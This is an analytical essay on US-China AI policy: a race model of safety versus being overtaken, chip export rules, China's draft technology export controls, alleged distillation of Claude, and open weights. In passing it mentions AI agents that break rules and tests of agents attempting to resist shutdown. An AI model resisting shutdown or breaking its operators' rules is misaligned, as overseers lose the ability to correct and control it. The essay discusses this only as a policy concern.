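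Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Lu writes, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they have the same concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) treats the concern as more genuine, reporting that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks when Anthropic's warnings drew attention in China.

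Decisions that require a government to sacrifice something are better evidence of its concern than speeches. On loss of control, the Chinese government has so far given developers advice but no test that they must pass. The most reasonable reading is that the government's concern is real but ranks below growth, social stability and catching up with the United States. Motive may matter less to negotiators than it seems, because a government that talks about the danger for tactical reasons can still sign an agreement and have inspectors check its compliance.

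### How much Chinese safety training would change the argument

A small extension of the race model shows when the quality of Chinese safety training matters. Suppose an American developer that races at full speed is certain to win, with a safety level of 0.5. If it slows down, it can reach 0.9, but a Chinese developer may win instead. Slowing down is the better choice as long as the chance of being overtaken is below

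0.4 / (0.9 − s(1 − e)),

where s is the Chinese developer's safety level and e is American hostility. The numbers are invented and only the pattern matters.

| Chinese safety training | Highest acceptable chance of being overtaken, e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a racing American developer's (s = 0.5) | 80% | 62% | 44% |
| Somewhat worse (s = 0.3) | 61% | 53% | 44% |
| Absent (s = 0) | 44% | 44% | 44% |

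Someone who considers a Chinese success as bad as a disaster may cite poor Chinese safeguards, but better safety training wouldn't change their conclusion. The evidence matters most to people who fear an accident more than they fear China.

Even if Chinese developers did no safety training, slowing down would still be the better choice in this example as long as the chance of being overtaken was below 44 percent. That threshold depends heavily on how much the extra time improves American safety. If safety rose only from 0.5 to 0.6, the threshold would drop to 17 percent. Someone who doubts that alignment researchers would use a slowdown well therefore has a stronger case for racing than someone who only distrusts DeepSeek.

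The public record shows that the leading Chinese developers do some safety training in general, since several have trained models to refuse harmful requests. The evidence on loss of control is much thinner on both sides. The best single guess is probably that Chinese training against it is somewhat worse than American training, because Chinese safety teams appear to be small and few Chinese companies describe any training of this kind. It could also be as good, given how often American agents misbehave.

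Poor Chinese safety training would also strengthen the case for helping Chinese developers improve it. Thorbecke recommends direct channels for American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information. A method that stops agents from resisting shutdown would reduce the danger whichever country won the race. Methods that also make agents more capable are harder to share, because sharing them would narrow the American lead.

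Russian safety training matters much less to arms-race arguments than Chinese safety training does. In the race model, when capabilities are public, only the gap between the two leading teams affects the winner's safety, and Sber and Yandex are well behind both American and Chinese developers. Downloading Chinese weights can't put them ahead of the companies that published them. Stealing an unreleased frontier model could bring Russia much closer, which is a reason for American and Chinese developers to guard their weights. Russian drones and malicious software remain dangerous, but a faster American frontier programme wouldn't reduce that danger.

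## What the evidence means for export controls

American chip controls are mainly meant to keep computing power away from Chinese and Russian military and intelligence work. That purpose doesn't depend on how well DeepSeek or Sber trains its models for safety, but people also defend and attack the controls on safety grounds. The weak misuse safeguards in Chinese models are only a limited argument for the controls, because the rules apply equally to careful and careless companies and don't affect weights that people have already downloaded. A better safety argument is that a larger American lead could give American companies more time for safety work, though nothing obliges them to use it that way.

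### What the United States restricts

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules rate a chip by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

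In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the policy on selling China chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, including the H200. American officials now judge these applications case by case, but still normally refuse applications for more powerful chips. The seller must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders, that shipments to China are at most half of those to American customers, and that the buyer screens remote users. None of the listed conditions concerns how the buyer trains or tests its models.

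Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's AI chips, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Beijing had meanwhile restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, so part of China's chip shortage results from its own government's policy.

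Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to supply chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

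The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) across linked data centres, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H200 chips. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months.

Russia is also under an arms embargo, so the remote-access rule covers Sber and Yandex. The January relaxation applied only to China and Macau, and officials still normally refuse to license advanced chips for Russia.

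The US has done less to control finished models. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, but the November rule is about computing power. That rule also formally removed the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exporting model weights, which officials had never enforced.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China's commerce and science ministries issued their own measure on 16 October 2026. One part is a registration duty that applies now, and the other is a draft list of technologies that China may restrict later.

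Under the announcement by China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026), a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can also order registration in other cases. The required information includes the parties involved, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price, but not safety test results.

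The draft was open for comment until 15 November. 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that the draft would restrict exports of a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The first threshold is about 30 times the computing used to train DeepSeek's V3, so the other two conditions will probably be met sooner. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

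| Model | Parameters | Ranked in the top ten | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | over 2 trillion | – | exempt, because the weights are public |
| Qwen3.8-Max | over 2 trillion | – | open version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | over 2 trillion | – | restricted, because the model is closed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | yes | exempt, because the weights are public |

It is less clear what happens when a company first publishes new weights, because that technology isn't yet public. A social media account linked to state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for both open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that officials want to know about open releases beforehand. Foreigners can still use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces, which the draft doesn't cover.

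The three thresholds are based on size and ability, so a model with excellent safeguards would face the same restriction as one with none. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the aim is to protect national security and keep core technology from leaving the country.

Two other entries in the draft relate more closely to misuse. One would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and the other would restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. The restriction may help explain why MiniMax offers M4's most sensitive abilities only to Chinese research institutions.

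### Keeping chips from careless developers

Supporters of chip controls sometimes argue that computing power should be kept from developers with weak safeguards. Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the best known on the subject, instead argues that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and that controls could stop China from getting them. His main fear was that China would gain military dominance, which it could do even with a perfectly obedient model.

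*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, relies more on safeguards. Remler writes that Chinese developers "systematically underinvest" in guardrails against cyber misuse, and that DeepSeek's R1 refuses harmful cyber requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. He wants officials to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. That makes sense for misuse, since a model that can shut down a power grid is dangerous even if a better one exists.

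The evidence on safeguards is more mixed now. R1 is an old example, and GLM-5.2, released in the same month as Remler's report, did much better in CAISI's tests. But GLM-5.2 was weak on requests that don't mention a crime, which supports Remler's general point.

Even if every Chinese safeguard were poor, chip controls would be a blunt remedy. They don't give Z.ai more chips for improving its refusals or DeepSeek fewer for neglecting them. They also don't affect American developers with low safety grades. A government that wanted to reward safety could make an H200 licence conditional on publishing dangerous-capability results for each major model. That would at least tie chip access to safety, though Chinese companies might refuse, especially while Beijing itself discourages the purchases.

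The official reasons for the November rule would hold even if safety training were good. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists its concerns as better weapons, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. A Chinese military unit can retrain a model to help with most of these, however well the original developer trained it to refuse.

### A larger lead and time for safety

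If Chinese companies have fewer chips, leading American companies can slow down with less risk that a rival will overtake them. The race model supports this, since a wider gap lets the leader take more care. However, export controls may also increase hostility.

Chinese developers say that a shortage of computing power is hurting them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. Remler quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, as saying in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) reports that nearly every AI researcher whom two visiting journalists met in China in May complained of too little computing power. These complaints are fairly credible, because a company gains little from telling investors that it is falling behind, though it might exaggerate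 to win state support.

Some restricted chips also get past the controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. The same source reports that the November remote-access rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, so that rule is having a large effect too.

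Remler cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that, without exports of advanced chips, the US would have more than ten times China's computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the computing used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, a tenfold disadvantage means a delay of about 18 months (ln 10 / ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years). CAISI estimated the actual lag in the spring at about eight months.

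The comparison is rough, because a country's total capacity isn't the same as the size of its largest training run. But it suggests that better methods, smuggled or rented chips, and distillation make up for much of the shortage. Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese companies would be without the controls, so the controls may account for most of the remaining lead or only a little.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, often argued that the controls had failed because they pushed China to develop its own chips. Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but China's refusal to admit 600,000 H200s fits his prediction. If Chinese chips become good enough, today's controls will have delayed China by a few years and used up much of America's influence over what comes afterwards. If they don't, China's own import restrictions will help limit its access to advanced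 chips, as the American controls are meant to do.

The time gained through export controls improves safety only if companies use it for safety work. A company with an eight-month lead could test a model for four extra months and still release it first, or it could use those months to train a stronger model. Neither the chip rules nor any other American law requires the extra testing, so people who defend export controls as a way to gain time should also support a rule or agreement on how companies use it.

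### Does scarcity reduce safety work?

Critics of the controls argue that a developer short of chips will cut safety work first. Moonshot technicians made a similar argument to visitors, saying that limited computing power left them little reason to study the dangers of superintelligence. Z.ai has said it is "pushing every chip to its limit just to serve inference", that is, to answer users' requests.

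Ordinary safety tests need surprisingly little computing. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agent tests, including attacks on a simulated power grid and attempts to resist shutdown, and each produces a million tokens. A model like V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and performs about two operations per parameter. The whole set then takes

10,000 × 10^6 × 2 × 37 × 10^9 ≈ 7 × 10^20 operations,

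or about 0.02 percent of the computing that trained V3. Real tests run less efficiently and have to be repeated, but even 50 times as much would be about 1 percent. The November threshold also leaves Chinese companies ample room to rent chips abroad for such tests.

A shortage of chips is therefore a poor excuse for not testing. American companies have far more chips, and their agents still break rules. Staff and time are more likely to be the constraints, since someone has to write the grid simulation, read the results and persuade a manager to delay the release.

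Chip scarcity could matter more for service-layer guardrails. A filter model a tenth the size of the main one, run on every conversation, would add roughly 10 percent to the computing power needed to serve each user. A company already short of chips would have to turn away some customers to run it. Concordia AI found that guardrails considerably improved V4 Pro's resistance to jailbreaks, so cutting them back to save chips would reduce safety.

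A chip shortage may also encourage companies to publish weights. A developer that can't serve all its users can let other companies run the model on their own chips, but people who use those copies don't get the developer's filters, only any that the host adds. Chinese companies had other reasons to publish weights, such as winning customers abroad, so the controls are at most a contributing cause.

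### Distillation and borrowed safety

Remler considers distillation China's most important way around the chip shortage, because a company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers needs less computing power to catch up. He calls distillation "adversarial" when the company takes those answers without permission, to distinguish it from training a smaller version of one's own model.

In February 2026, Anthropic published the most specific accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours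 of the model's release.

These details are harder to explain away than a similarity between two models' answers. But Anthropic did not publish the account records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also competes with the three companies and used the accusation to argue for chip controls. DeepSeek's denial concerned OpenAI's answers and the last phase of pre-training. It doesn't address Claude or the later training stages, where copied answers would be most useful.

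The numbers are also a poor measure of how much each company gained. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens, about 0.1 percent of the text used to pre-train its Kimi K2 model. But good examples of agents at work are much more valuable per token than web text, so even a small share could matter a great deal.

Anthropic warned that models trained on another model's answers are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but whether they do depends on which answers the copying company uses. Engineers who want better code will probably delete any refusals as failures, though a company could deliberately collect refusals to make its model safer.

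Some traits can pass from one model to another through training data that doesn't mention them. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model trained on number sequences generated by another model could pick up that model's preferences, such as a preference for owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models. Claude and Kimi have different base models, so Moonshot is unlikely to have copied Claude's caution by accident in this way.

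Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers. That could transfer safety standards without copying any refusals, because giving low grades to instructions for attacks trains the model to avoid them. But DeepSeek chooses the grading criteria, and Anthropic said that DeepSeek had also used Claude to write politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions. So an American model can help train a Chinese one in content control, misuse safeguards or neither.

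Preventing distillation would therefore slow Chinese capabilities more reliably than it would affect the safety of Chinese models, for better or worse. Uren describes a proposed American law that would let AI companies share information about distillation campaigns without breaking competition law. In July 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and threatened to put companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Z.ai has been on that list since January 2025 and has kept releasing stronger models.

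### Controls and trust

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two leaders made this agreement in September 2026, while the chip controls remained in place. This is evidence against another objection to the controls, that China won't cooperate on safety with a country trying to hold back its industry, although Beijing's angry reaction to Amodei's plan shows that the resentment is real.

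Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. But the two leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne.

This is good evidence that export controls don't prevent modest promises. It is much weaker evidence that they wouldn't prevent inspections or access to unreleased models, which would require each side to reveal secrets. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that American inspectors would use what they learned to tighten the controls. Inspectors also can't monitor a million smuggled chips whose owners have strong reasons to hide them.

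Remler calls advocates of safety cooperation with Beijing "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power. Uren wants both tighter chip controls and talks to persuade China to limit the spread of the most capable hacking models. He expects Chinese regulators to restrict such models eventually, because attacks with them would embarrass the party. Uren's position fits the record better, since cooperation on limiting these models requires only that both governments see the same hackers as a threat.

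Washington might also use the controls to bargain, by offering to license more H200s in return for joint tests. That offer is worth less while Beijing is turning H200s away.

### Weights that are already public

Open weights limit what chip controls can achieve. If the United States had stopped all chip exports in August 2026, criminals could still have used Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July. Running the model takes expensive hardware, but a criminal outside China can rent it while staying well below the remote-access threshold. Chip controls still have a real benefit, because they can delay the next, more dangerous model.

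In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China recommended instead keeping Chinese open models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. A ban on Chinese AI agents in grid control rooms would protect operators from hijacking and political bias, but it would not stop an attacker from using the same model against the grid. Attackers could also use American open models, since users can remove their refusals too.

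Most of Remler's six recommendations are meant to gather information. He wants the Commerce Department to publish risk assessments within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release and the Energy Department to run classified tests. He also wants cybersecurity alerts, testing guidance for cloud companies, monthly meetings with allies and twice-yearly reports on China's AI industry. Such reports are easier to justify on present evidence than punishing particular companies, because they would be useful whether the results were good or bad.

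Many American companies oppose measures that would cut them off from these models. After Bessent's threat, 76 of them signed a letter defending open weights. They have a commercial interest in cheap models, but safety researchers benefit from open weights too.

China may do more than the US to slow the spread of the strongest Chinese open models. If Beijing requires a licence before the first publication of any top-ten model, it could block a release, which American chip rules cannot do. Blocking releases would make misuse harder, but CAISI and other foreign testers would lose their best access to Chinese models.

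### If Chinese safety training proved good

If inspectors confirmed that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were as good as any American company at training their models against both misuse and loss of control, the argument for denying chips to careless developers would no longer apply to them. The argument for using export controls to gain time would be weaker, because being overtaken by a careful rival is less dangerous, but it would still hold for anyone who thinks that even the best current training is inadequate for much stronger models.

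The military argument for the controls would hardly change, since an army can retrain a well-behaved model and would find a reliable one useful. Amodei's fear of Chinese dominance might even grow, because a model that obeys its operators is more useful to a government. The controls on Russia would also remain, as their main justification is the war in Ukraine.

Even excellent refusal training would only partly reduce concern about open weights, because cheap retraining removes the refusals. The remaining danger would depend on the model's capabilities and on whether its developer had removed the most harmful ones before publishing it.
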